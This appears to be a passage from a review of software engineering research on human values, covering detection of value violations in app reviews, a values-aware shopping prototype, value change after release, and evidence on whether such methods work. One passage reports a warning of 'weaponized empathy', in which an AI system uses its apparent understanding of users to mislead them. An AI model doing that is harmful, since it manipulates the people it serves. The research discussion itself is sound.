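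Faithfulness to the user's intent does not solve this, because the user is the manager. An agent that asked good questions would learn what the manager wants, and might build an app that fits those wishes more closely but is still wrong for the residents. The manager can instead ask the agent to list every choice it made that affects anyone else, and to write each one as a requirement with its reason. The residents can then read a requirement such as "The app shows the time of each visit, so that relatives can see when a resident is alone" and reject it before anyone installs the app.

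## Finding and correcting value violations after release

Software can pass every check before release and still damage what people care about once they depend on it. Realised values are those that result from actual use, so nobody can observe them before people use the software. Developers therefore need ways to find violations in released software and to work out what to change.

### What users complain about

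A popular app can receive thousands of reviews a day, too many for its developers to read, so researchers have looked for ways to search them automatically. *Ethical software requirements from user reviews* (Sorathiya and Ginde, 2024) found 47 studies from 2015 to August 2024 that examined ethical concerns in what users write.

Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, searched reviews for violations of the full range of Schwartz's values. They collected 22,607 recent reviews of 12 Android apps, including Pinterest, Minecraft, Telegram, TikTok and two parking apps, and analysed the 22,119 that had at least three words. Their program used a dictionary of words related to 50 of Schwartz's more specific values. It flagged a violation if words for a value made up at least 5% of a review and the review's tone was negative or neutral. To test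 the program, two researchers labelled 709 reviews by hand. By their judgement, 69% of the violations it flagged were real (its precision), and it found 83% of the violations they had identified (its recall).

The program reported 5,851 violations, which Obie and colleagues give as 26.5% of the reviews. Benevolence accounted for 35.3% of the violations and self-direction for 25.6%, while tradition and conformity each accounted for less than 1%. Correcting for the program's error rates would lower the overall share to about 22%. The share may be lower still, because 5,851 may be the number of violations rather than the number of reviews containing them. A review could be labeled with several values, and the counts for the ten values add up to exactly 5,851.

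The ranking of values is less reliable than the total. Four fifths of the benevolence cases came under "helpful", which people use to say whether any app works, but Schwartz's benevolence concerns the welfare of people one is close to. The program also counted a bug with Minecraft's parrots as a violation of obedience, because the player had "tamed" them. Individual reviews are more useful. One disabled user who could not walk far had hoped a parking app would find a space at a hospital, but it found none. An engineer can act on that complaint without deciding which of Schwartz's values was violated.

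### Detecting dishonesty automatically

Obie, Shahin and colleagues (2022) studied a single value, honesty, in *On the Violation of Honesty in Mobile Apps*. From 236,660 reviews of 713 apps, they kept the 4,885 that contained any of 48 words related to honesty. Analysts read all of these and found 401 that reported a violation.

| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 401 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair fees | 106 | 26% |
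| Cheating systems | 93 | 23% |
| No service | 64 | 16% |
| False advertisements | 55 | 14% |
| Unfair cancellation and refund policies | 48 | 12% |
| Subscriptions started without clear consent | 33 | 8% |
| Fraudulent-looking apps | 29 | 7% |
| Inaccurate information | 15 | 4% |
| Impersonation | 9 | 2% |
| Deletion of reviews | 6 | 1.5% |

To automate the reading, the researchers trained five kinds of classifier on the 401 violations and 401 other reviews that contained honesty words but reported no violation. The best was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of text. It had a precision of 95% and a recall of 84%, which combine to give an F1 score of 0.89.

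These figures would be worse in practice. Half of the reviews in the experiment reported violations, compared with only 8% of the 4,885 reviews that passed the keyword filter. The classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless reviews. If its error rates held for the filtered reviews, it would find 337 of the 401 violations but also raise about 240 false alarms, so only 58% of its warnings would be correct. This estimate is uncertain because the published error rates appear to come from a batch of 81 reviews with two false alarms. A later detector from the same group, a neural network, reached an F1 score of 0.92 but wrongly flagged 23% of 401 harmless reviews it had not seen before. At that rate, about three in four of its warnings would be false.

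Such a detector can still save developers a lot of time, as long as somebody reads what it flags. Keyword filtering causes a different problem, because a review that contains none of the keywords never reaches the classifier. *CMER* (Sorathiya and Ginde, 2025) uses language models to avoid this. One model tests whether a review implies any of 17 statements, such as "The app collects more financial data than necessary". A second, larger model then checks whether the review concerns privacy or security.

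Sorathiya and Ginde applied this method to 382,432 one- and two-star reviews of eight investment apps. It found 2,178 relevant reviews that an earlier keyword search had missed, about twice as many as the 1,058 in that study's hand-checked set. It can also avoid selecting irrelevant reviews. The earlier study had treated "social security" as a sign of a privacy concern, even where a customer was only complaining about a fault in uploading the card. However, the 17 statements come from a list of known risks in financial apps, so the method could still miss a complaint about an unfamiliar kind of harm.

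### Values in issue trackers

Developers also discuss complaints in issue trackers, where they and their users report faults and propose changes. Nurwidyantoro, Shahin and colleagues (2021) examined 1,097 issues from the Android apps Signal (messaging), K-9 (email) and Focus (web browsing). They identified 20 value themes, of which privacy, freedom, usability and efficiency were the most common. An app's statement of its values seemed to affect which values people discussed. Signal and Focus both promote privacy, so privacy may be less prominent in issues for other software.

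Value violations are harder to detect automatically in issues than in reviews. Some of the same researchers trained a classifier on these issues. It recognised about 73% of those that involved a value, but also flagged about 27% of those that did not, and it could not identify which value was involved. However, an issue often leads directly to a code change, so engineers can link a complaint to its repair more easily than with a review.

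### From a complaint to a correction

A review is good evidence that someone feels wronged, but the reviewer may be wrong about the cause. Many of the complaints about cheating came from people who had lost games and suspected that the dice were rigged. Obie and colleagues labelled these complaints as violations because they were studying users' perceptions. Before changing anything, the developers would need to record many rolls and check whether the dice are fair. If they are, the developers might publish the results, because altering the dice would make the game less honest. Other complaints are easier to check, and a tester could almost immediately check the report from a user who paid for 60 minutes of parking and saw the timer start at 54 minutes and 59 seconds.

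Engineers then have to turn the complaint into a requirement. For example, when users object that an app charged them without warning after a free trial, Obie and colleagues suggest reading this as a request for transparency. One requirement might be that the app notifies users three days before the first payment and lets them cancel from the same message.

Users sometimes complain about something the company intended. Several reviewers could subscribe with a button in the app but had to find a website to cancel. If the company wanted cancelling to be difficult, its developers have no fault to fix, and someone with authority over the business has to change that goal. When the same researchers later surveyed app developers, one said that business policy sometimes made a fix impossible.

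### What complaints leave out

Suppose that 100 of an app's 10,000 users write reviews and 22 of them report the same violation. If the other 78 reviewers had no such trouble, anywhere from 22 to 9,922 users could be affected. Reviews omit people who give up on an app without writing one and people who are afraid to complain. Developers may also remove some criticism, since some users in the honesty study accused them of deleting their reviews.

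App reviews leave out people who never use the software. For example, relatives who can see when a care home resident has visitors might give the home's app five stars, while the resident has no account and so can't post an objection.

Some harms are also invisible to the people who suffer them. A man with an unnecessary motion sensor in his bedroom cannot tell from his own case that the software makes this mistake more often with men. Likewise, only a comparison of ZIP codes with census data revealed the pattern in Amazon's deliveries. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that software respects people's values, so developers also need to compare outcomes between groups and ask affected people directly.

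Engineers can also examine the software itself. Doing this by hand is laborious and prone to bias, so Mougouei, Rafi and colleagues (2025), in *Venturing ChatGPT's lens to explore human values in software artifacts*, tried using ChatGPT to identify values in mobile APIs, the ready-made functions that a phone's operating system offers to apps. Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*, then asked it to explain how 1,200 Android and iOS APIs might lead to value violations and under what conditions. They found its inferences reasonably accurate but incomplete. Some of its explanations were unfounded or took the reasoning too far, and its persuasive writing made these errors hard to recognise, so the method includes human review. It can identify possible violations before anyone has complained, but engineers still have to find out whether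 they happen in a particular app.

### A shopping basket that compares values with choices

Users' choices provide evidence of their values even when they give no written feedback. *Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that compares the values users state with what they do. The idea is that people understand their values better when making a real decision than when answering questions during design.

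Users first state a value and define it in concrete terms. One person might define sustainability as seasonal, local food, while another might define it as organic farming and animal welfare. They also specify details, such as whether "local" means from the same region or the same country. This brings the value to the instantiation level, where it applies to particular acts and situations.

The software then monitors users' choices for mismatches with these definitions. When it finds one, it notifies the user, recommends alternatives that fit better, and prompts the user to reflect. The user can carry on as before, follow the recommendation, or revise the definition of the value. The software uses any revised definition in the next round. Engineers already build systems that monitor and adjust themselves in a similar loop, but here the user makes the adjustment.

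Bennaceur and colleagues built a prototype for food shopping that covers sustainability, culture and social good. For culture, it checks whether a product's ingredients are part of the shopper's diet. For the other two, shoppers rate the importance of each attribute on a ten-point scale, and the tool calculates a weighted average:

satisfaction = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each w is the importance of an attribute, and each s is the degree to which the product has it, here 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose a shopper who cares about sustainability is choosing between two kinds of tomato.

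| Attribute | Importance | Imported tomatoes | Local tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recyclable packaging | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Travelled no more than 1,500 miles | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Satisfaction | | 5/16 = 0.31 | 11/16 = 0.69 |

The tool would recommend the local tomatoes. Shoppers can also make an attribute a hard constraint. If this shopper did that with the distance limit, the tool would rule out the imported tomatoes whatever their score.

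### When words and conduct disagree

Suppose the shopper keeps buying the imported tomatoes. Her purchase history alone doesn't show why. They may cost half as much, or the shop may sell out of local ones before she finishes work. In either case, her stated value is the better guide to what she cares about, and a cheaper or more reliable supply of local tomatoes would help her act on it. But she may instead have discovered that avoiding pesticides matters more to her than how far the tomatoes travel, in which case her purchases are the better guide and she should change her ratings.

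Bennaceur and colleagues recognise that cost, availability and other values can affect what people buy. Some apparent mismatches are also exceptions the user accepts. For example, a vegan might eat vegetarian food with friends at a restaurant, and someone who usually buys only local food might make an exception for wine. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore leave the decision to the user, who is best placed to know the reason for a choice. They also consider this control essential in software that supports behaviour change.

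Users can misuse the freedom to redefine a value, even without meaning to. If the shopper raises her distance limit from 1,500 to 12,000 miles, hardly any food will exceed it. The imported tomatoes have travelled just as far as before, but the looser limit removes the mismatch, and they now score 13/16, or 0.81, which is higher than the local ones. The tool could at least keep the old definition and ask her why she changed it, so that she can later see whether she changed her mind or only wanted the warnings to stop.

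Inferring values from behaviour alone would be worse. With these two products, the imported tomatoes score higher only if the weight on organic farming exceeds the other two weights combined. A program that learned the weights from her purchases would conclude that she cared that much about organic farming, even if she was only saving money. It would then recommend more imported food and treat any resulting purchase as further confirmation. It would also be unlikely to report a violation, because it would keep adjusting the weights to fit whatever she did. At the care home, the same kind of program would conclude that residents welcome every visitor, when they press "Approve" to stop the chime.

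Conversations give a program more information than receipts do, but inferring people's values from them is still difficult. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people exchanged messages with a chatbot over a month. An AI model then used the conversations to predict how each person would answer a 57-item questionnaire about Schwartz's values. Its predictions matched the participants' answers moderately well, but it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Participants objected when it inferred too much from what they had happened to mention or missed cultural nuances.

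Even so, 13 of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them. Users may also accept a convincing profile that is wrong. It is safer to show users an inferred profile as a draft they can correct than to base decisions on a profile they can't see.

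The shopping basket is a proof of concept, and Bennaceur and colleagues report no trial of whether it changes what people buy or how they understand their values. It also suits situations in which users are free to choose an alternative, such as different tomatoes. A care home resident cannot choose a different lock, so a report of a mismatch would have to reach someone who can change the system, and that person may have other priorities. Bennaceur and colleagues plan to include the values of organisations, such as profit, in later versions.

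### Values that change after release

New technology can change what a whole society values, not only how one shopper defines sustainability. Van de Poel and the philosopher Olya Kudina explain this using John Dewey's pragmatism. They treat values as tools that people bring from earlier experience to judge new situations. When people's immediate reaction to a situation conflicts with these values, they start to examine what is wrong and may change their values as a result.

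Sometimes people's understanding of a value changes only in specific contexts. When people began to wear Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, the established idea of privacy was mostly about information. But some people felt uncomfortable when someone wore the glasses at dinner, whether or not the camera was recording. This led to more specific notions of privacy, including privacy in a physical space, but did not change how people understood privacy in general.

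In other cases, the new understanding spreads. Van de Poel and Kudina suggest that the internet originally favoured remembering and storing everything. People then experienced the consequences. One teacher, for example, lost a job over an old Facebook photograph that showed bottles of alcohol. Around 2014, court cases against Google helped to make the "right to be forgotten" a lasting and more general concern.

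A value can also emerge without a predecessor. They argue that sustainability did so from the 1980s, in response to the tension between economic development and environmental problems. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the more recent example of social media, where truth and the prevention of harm emerged as values after fake news and political polarisation spread, and now guide decisions about which messages to allow.

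These changes call for different kinds of maintenance. If a value changes only locally, a new setting may be enough, such as one that turns off a care home's cameras during meals. If the general understanding of the value changes, engineers have to revise the norm and everything that depends on it. For example, if a system was built to keep every record, a right to be forgotten requires a way to delete data from backups and from copies held by other companies. Traceability links can help engineers find the parts they need to change.

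When a new value emerges, engineers may have no links to follow, because nobody wrote a requirement for it. They then have to go back to stakeholders. Automatic searches may miss the new value, since a dictionary of 50 established values has no entry for one that people have only begun to describe. Somebody should therefore regularly read a random sample of the reviews that the searches did not flag.

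*Understanding technology-induced value change* suggests designing AI systems so that people can later adjust them to new values. An earlier paper, *Design for value change* (2018), classifies value changes and proposes several technical features for dealing with them. But a system that is easy to adjust is also easier to weaken. If the care home can reprogram its locks when residents come to see visit records as a threat to privacy, the manager can also reprogram them to no longer require permission. Van de Poel's earlier suggestion of making some rules unchangeable would prevent this, but it would also lock in today's understanding of privacy. A reasonable compromise would be to require the residents' agreement before anyone changes these rules, and to record every change and the reason for it.

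## Whether the methods are used and whether they work

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far, and many tried them out with students or small groups of volunteers. They know little about how many software companies use such methods, and less about whether the resulting software serves people's values better.

### How much research deals with values

Perera and colleagues judged 216 software engineering papers, 16% of those they classified, to be directly relevant to human values. The raters could not agree on another 29. The share of relevant papers showed no significant trend between 2015 and 2018, but it varied widely by venue, from 3 of 64 papers in one leading journal to 29 of 36 in a conference track on software engineering in society.

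Security was the largest category, with 80 of the 216 papers (37%, though the researchers report 41%). The most common single value was "helpful", with 38 papers, followed by privacy and protecting the environment. No papers fell under tradition, stimulation or hedonism.

Some of the labels are generous. One paper counted as "helpful" because it described a website that guides newcomers to open-source projects, and another as protecting the environment because it made phone apps use less power. However, the researchers left out specialist venues on requirements engineering, and Shahin and colleagues later found that the *Requirements Engineering Journal* had published more methods for handling values than any other venue. The overall figure could be too high or too low. The raters' agreement on relevance (0.92, where 1 is perfect) is little reassurance, because the researchers calculated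 it after the raters had met to settle their differences.

It is also unclear what share of papers should address values. Perera and colleagues accept that a paper on a new way to analyse code need not do so, but they argue that 16% is too low because most of Schwartz's values had no papers about them. This argument is not entirely convincing, since a general method for eliciting values can apply to tradition as well as privacy, and about 8% of the relevant papers dealt with values in general.

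*Two Integration Pathways in Human-Centered Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives a more recent count for a neighbouring field. It found 56 studies of user-centred or human-centred requirements work, the earliest from 1993. Publications rose steadily after 2010, with peaks of six in 2019 and 2021. This suggests growing interest in users, but it does not show whether the share of research on values has changed.

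### What the published solutions cover

Shahin and colleagues sorted their 51 solutions by the part of software development they support. Some solutions count in more than one row.

| Area | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 33 | The Value Story workshop |
| Design | 15 | Cards that prompt designers to discuss values |
| Implementation | 5 | A language for writing fairness conditions, which the program checks as it runs |
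| Testing | 8 | Themis, which can test whether changing only an applicant's race changes a loan decision |
| Team organisation | 9 | The Values Q-sort for software practitioners |

The solutions in the survey are most often meant to capture values. The survey's introduction gives the total for this purpose as 31, but its detailed list includes only 24. Far fewer solutions help programmers write code that respects a value or help testers check whether the code respects it.

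Of the 51 solutions, 32 are general and can handle any value, while the other 19 are specialised and each deal with one or two, most often fairness or trust. Only 14 have software to support them, including about half of the specialised solutions (10) and one in eight of the general ones (4). This makes sense, because a program can test for fairness once somebody has defined it as equal treatment of two applicants who differ only in race. Users of a general method have to supply that definition themselves.

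Shahin and colleagues' figures exclude purely technical work on security and privacy and most research on fairness in machine learning, all areas with many tools. The figures also stop at 2020, before the SLEEC rule checkers and most of the work on detecting violations in app reviews, so the gap in testing is probably smaller now.

The survey's findings on evaluation are less encouraging.

| How far researchers had evaluated the solution | Solutions |
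|---|---|
| Proposed it, usually without solid validation | 29 |
| Tested it, but not in industry | 13 |
| Studied its consequences in practice | 6 |
| Offered a philosophical argument, an opinion or an account of experience | 3 |

Even six may be too many. One of them is the small hospital study by Proynova and colleagues, in which the links between values and features were only illustrative. Another, judging by its title, is about business value. The classification can also be too strict. It lists Thew and Sutcliffe's method as not used in industry, although four analysts tried it in their own workplaces. But reclassifying a few solutions would not change the main finding that researchers had seldom checked what happened when people used these methods at work.

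### An app for homeless people

In *The Impact of Considering Human Values during Requirements Engineering Activities*, Perera, Hoda and colleagues (2021) set out to test the assumption behind much of this work, that thinking explicitly about values leads to software that serves those values better. They surveyed 56 software practitioners online for about half an hour each. Three quarters of them worked on requirements at least a couple of times a week.

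The participants first saw Schwartz's ten values and marked the ones they knew. They then read about WeCare, an imaginary app to help homeless people in Australia find shelter, food and health care. They could choose standard features, such as a search function, and suggest up to seven of their own, naming a value for each. After a three-minute video about values, they could revise their suggestions, but almost nobody did. Finally, they saw the ten values again, with definitions and examples, and were asked whether they could think of matching features.

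The participants suggested 66 features, 29 of them in response to the final question. The researchers classed ten as unexpected because they went beyond the description of the app. These included a kiosk for people without a phone and a way for homeless people to sell their art. Nine of the ten came after the final question, and six came from people who had earlier said the app needed nothing more.

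This is some evidence that a list of values prompts ideas, but the study had no control group. People often think of more when asked again, and nobody was asked again without the list. Every participant had also seen Schwartz's values before giving the earlier answers, so those answers are not a clean baseline. The researchers describe the scenario as neutral about values, but in it the app was supposed to respect users' privacy and ensure their security. Experience may also have mattered, since the people who suggested unexpected features had worked in software for nine years on average, compared with about six for the whole sample.

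The number of features is weak evidence of their quality. The researchers classed 17 of the 66 features as values or qualities related to values, and some of these were single words, such as "Forgiving", that no programmer could build. No homeless person judged the suggestions. The participant who proposed the kiosk guessed at a problem that the students designing an app for women fleeing violence discovered by talking to the women. Because nobody built WeCare, the study measured what practitioners suggest when they think about values and did not test the assumption about finished software.

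### What happens in companies

For *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?* (2021), Hussain, Shahin and colleagues spent a year with the IT unit of a large public organisation. The unit had about 500 staff and used the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe), a popular way to coordinate many teams that release software in short cycles. They interviewed 16 people and sat in on about 45 hours of planning meetings, each attended by about 25 teams.

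The researchers mostly heard conversations about functions, deadlines and dependencies between teams. Related ideas such as accessibility occasionally appeared on a storyboard, but nobody discussed values explicitly. The room was too large for the researchers to hear every conversation. However, they had chosen this organisation because it had written down its values and wanted to build them into its software, so an organisation without written values or that aim would probably discuss values even less. An engineer who coordinated several teams called the framework "a little soulless" because it concentrated on business value.

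Privacy was an exception among the organisation's values, the rest of which had only a page in a handbook. The organisation had a privacy officer, and every project had to go through a formal conversation about what data it collected and where it stored them. Written directives covered privacy and security. One manager said that companies spend heavily on complying with data-protection law because they fear fines.

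The participants had many ideas for treating other values in the same way. Eleven of the 16 wanted to write values into user stories, because stories are the work that programmers complete. In one analyst's example, a user wants to share the system with trusted advisers "so that I feel empowered". Others proposed new roles, including a "values champion" to keep people discussing values and a "values translator" to explain them to developers. A developer warned that people who can do this translating are "unicorns", and Winkler raised a similar doubt about where companies would find a value lead. Participants also disagreed about whether to raise values at daily meetings. One expected colleagues to ignore a question they heard every morning.

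Hussain and colleagues conclude that existing agile methods can accommodate human values with modest changes, but nobody had tried those changes. The researchers asked people where values could be included, and it is much easier to suggest a new line in a user story than to keep it there when a deadline approaches.

*Human Values in Software Engineering* (Hussain, Perera and colleagues, 2021) reports a separate set of interviews with 31 practitioners at two organisations, which it presents as contrasting cases. Both organisations had strong statements of values. The study found that organisational culture significantly affects how software teams address values.

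Later work mostly agrees. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) reviews research on practice and concludes that many of the difficulties come from social and organisational factors, such as how well practitioners can persuade decision-makers, rather than from a lack of tools. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) reports that companies are reluctant to pay for work on ethical implications, and that economic pressure limits how far developers can act on their own values. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical concerns often depend on individual initiative, which it considers unsustainable without institutional support. According to research cited in *PerspectiveCoach* (2026), knowledge of what users value can also get lost as it passes through the organisation.

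Some researchers still think the methods are the problem. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) states that practical ways to elicit values are lacking, though it relies on an earlier publication for this claim. Both explanations can be true of different companies. A team that has never thought about its indirect stakeholders could learn a lot from a four-hour workshop. But the engineers at Volkswagen who objected to the emissions software already knew what was wrong, and a better elicitation method would not have helped them against a supervisor who had decided to go ahead.

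Companies may address values more readily after someone complains. The five experienced developers interviewed for *Towards an Understanding of Developers' Perceptions of Transparency in Software Development* (2023) described a systematic process for fixing reported violations of transparency. The sample is small, and the developers were describing their own conduct. Such a process can also start only after the software has affected someone who is able to report it.

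### Five requirements for better methods

Herrmann and colleagues argue that existing approaches are inadequate for "value-critical systems", such as credit scoring, health tracking and social media, where alignment with stakeholders' values is central to design, operation and acceptance. Besides criticizing quality standards and value dams and flows, they object to relying on human oversight because users seldom have the information or authority to supervise an algorithm. When users choose among suggestions from a generative AI system, the system has already determined their options, so they may only appear to have control.

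They also criticise value sensitive design for focusing on the period before release and for offering no concrete way to turn values into system properties. They derive five requirements from these criticisms. The table compares these requirements with tools from earlier sections.

| Requirement | A tool that partly meets it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the variety of values among cultures, organisations and individuals | The algorithm that sorts people into groups with separate agreements | It works only from individuals' answers |
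| Make values explicit and trace them through to outcomes | The Value Register in IEEE 7000 | Few organisations have documented using one |
| Support negotiation over trade-offs | The HM-Req dashboard of conflicting values | Nobody has checked its scores against real disagreements |
| Evaluate systems by how their behaviour realises values | Fairness tests such as Themis, and detectors of complaints in app reviews | Values such as dignity have no comparable test, and the detectors raise many false alarms |
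| Keep adapting systems as values change | The shopping basket that compares stated values with purchases | It has had no reported trial, and it adjusts recommendations, not the shop |

The criticism is therefore too broad. Herrmann and colleagues discuss ethics frameworks, human oversight, quality models, inclusive design and value sensitive design, but not IEEE 7000, SLEEC rules or the methods for computing a compromise. Engineers can already turn some values into checkable rules and trace those rules back to their source. The criticism is fairer when applied to the field as a whole, because each tool covers part of the job and researchers have rarely connected them. An engineer trying to meet all five requirements would have to transfer values manually from a workshop into a goal model, then into rules, and later into a search of user reviews.

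*Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (2021) suggests connecting some of these methods through a display that would help a team keep track of values during a project. The researchers built a prototype and discussed it with 15 practitioners, who thought it would be useful to managers, developers and testers. They considered requirements documents and discussions of issues the best sources of information for the dashboard. It would thus help teams work with explicit values and perhaps trace them. However, it would show only what the team and its users had written about a value such as privacy, and the software could still leak data.

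The requirements are not yet detailed enough to test a method against. Under the first, engineers must group stakeholders finely enough to preserve important differences but not so finely that the groups become unmanageable, and there is no way to tell when they have succeeded. Herrmann and colleagues do identify a serious risk in cultures that defer strongly to authority, where engineers may hear most people's values only through those in charge. The students in Nepal similarly came to depend on ward leaders to reach blood donors.

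They are more specific about evaluation. They recommend combining statistical measures with surveys and interviews, and they consider stakeholders best placed to judge whether a system addresses their values. Engineers need the statistics to detect unfairness like the fall predictor's, and they need surveys and interviews to learn whether a resident feels watched. The paper is short and conceptual, and it leaves building a system that meets the five requirements to future work.

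### From elicited values to released software

By 2023 there were more than 18 value-oriented frameworks for developing software, and some of their creators claimed that the frameworks lead to ethical systems. Winkler observed that year that nobody had developed the same software in parallel under different frameworks. Researchers usually support these claims with case studies. A case study can show that a method is workable, but not what the same team would have built without it.

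Winkler's solution is to measure the ethical and innovative potential of the requirements, which avoids the expense of building anything. That is a reasonable first test, because a method that produces poor requirements is unlikely to lead to good software. But a method that passes may still not work, since even a plausible requirement can fail in use, as the one for the chiming door panel did.

Other evaluations stop at different stages of development. The comparison of the Value Story workshop with ordinary workshops ended with the user stories, Iqbal and colleagues stopped at goal models, and Pfister and colleagues stopped at the wording of requirements. Bennaceur and colleagues observed behaviour, but only in a simulator, and they did not compare their process with another. Researchers who study app reviews start with released software and usually cannot tell which values, if any, its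 developers elicited.

A study linking the use of a method to its results after release would not need new technology. An organisation like the one Hussain and colleagues visited, with 25 teams planning in the same room, could randomly assign about half of them to use a method such as the Value Story workshop. The others would spend the same number of hours on ordinary requirements work, so that extra attention alone could not explain a difference. Six months after release, evaluators who did not know which teams had used the method would examine complaints, compare outcomes between groups of users, and interview people affected by the software, including those who never log in.

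But the teams would be building different products and might copy each other's ideas, so even 25 could be too few to detect a modest effect. In a smaller version, several teams could build the same system, such as the care home's visitor log, and residents could live with each version for a month. The researchers would need to record at the start which values the residents had named and what would count as serving those values. Otherwise a team could score well for large buttons and cheerful colours even if its log still showed relatives when a resident was alone.
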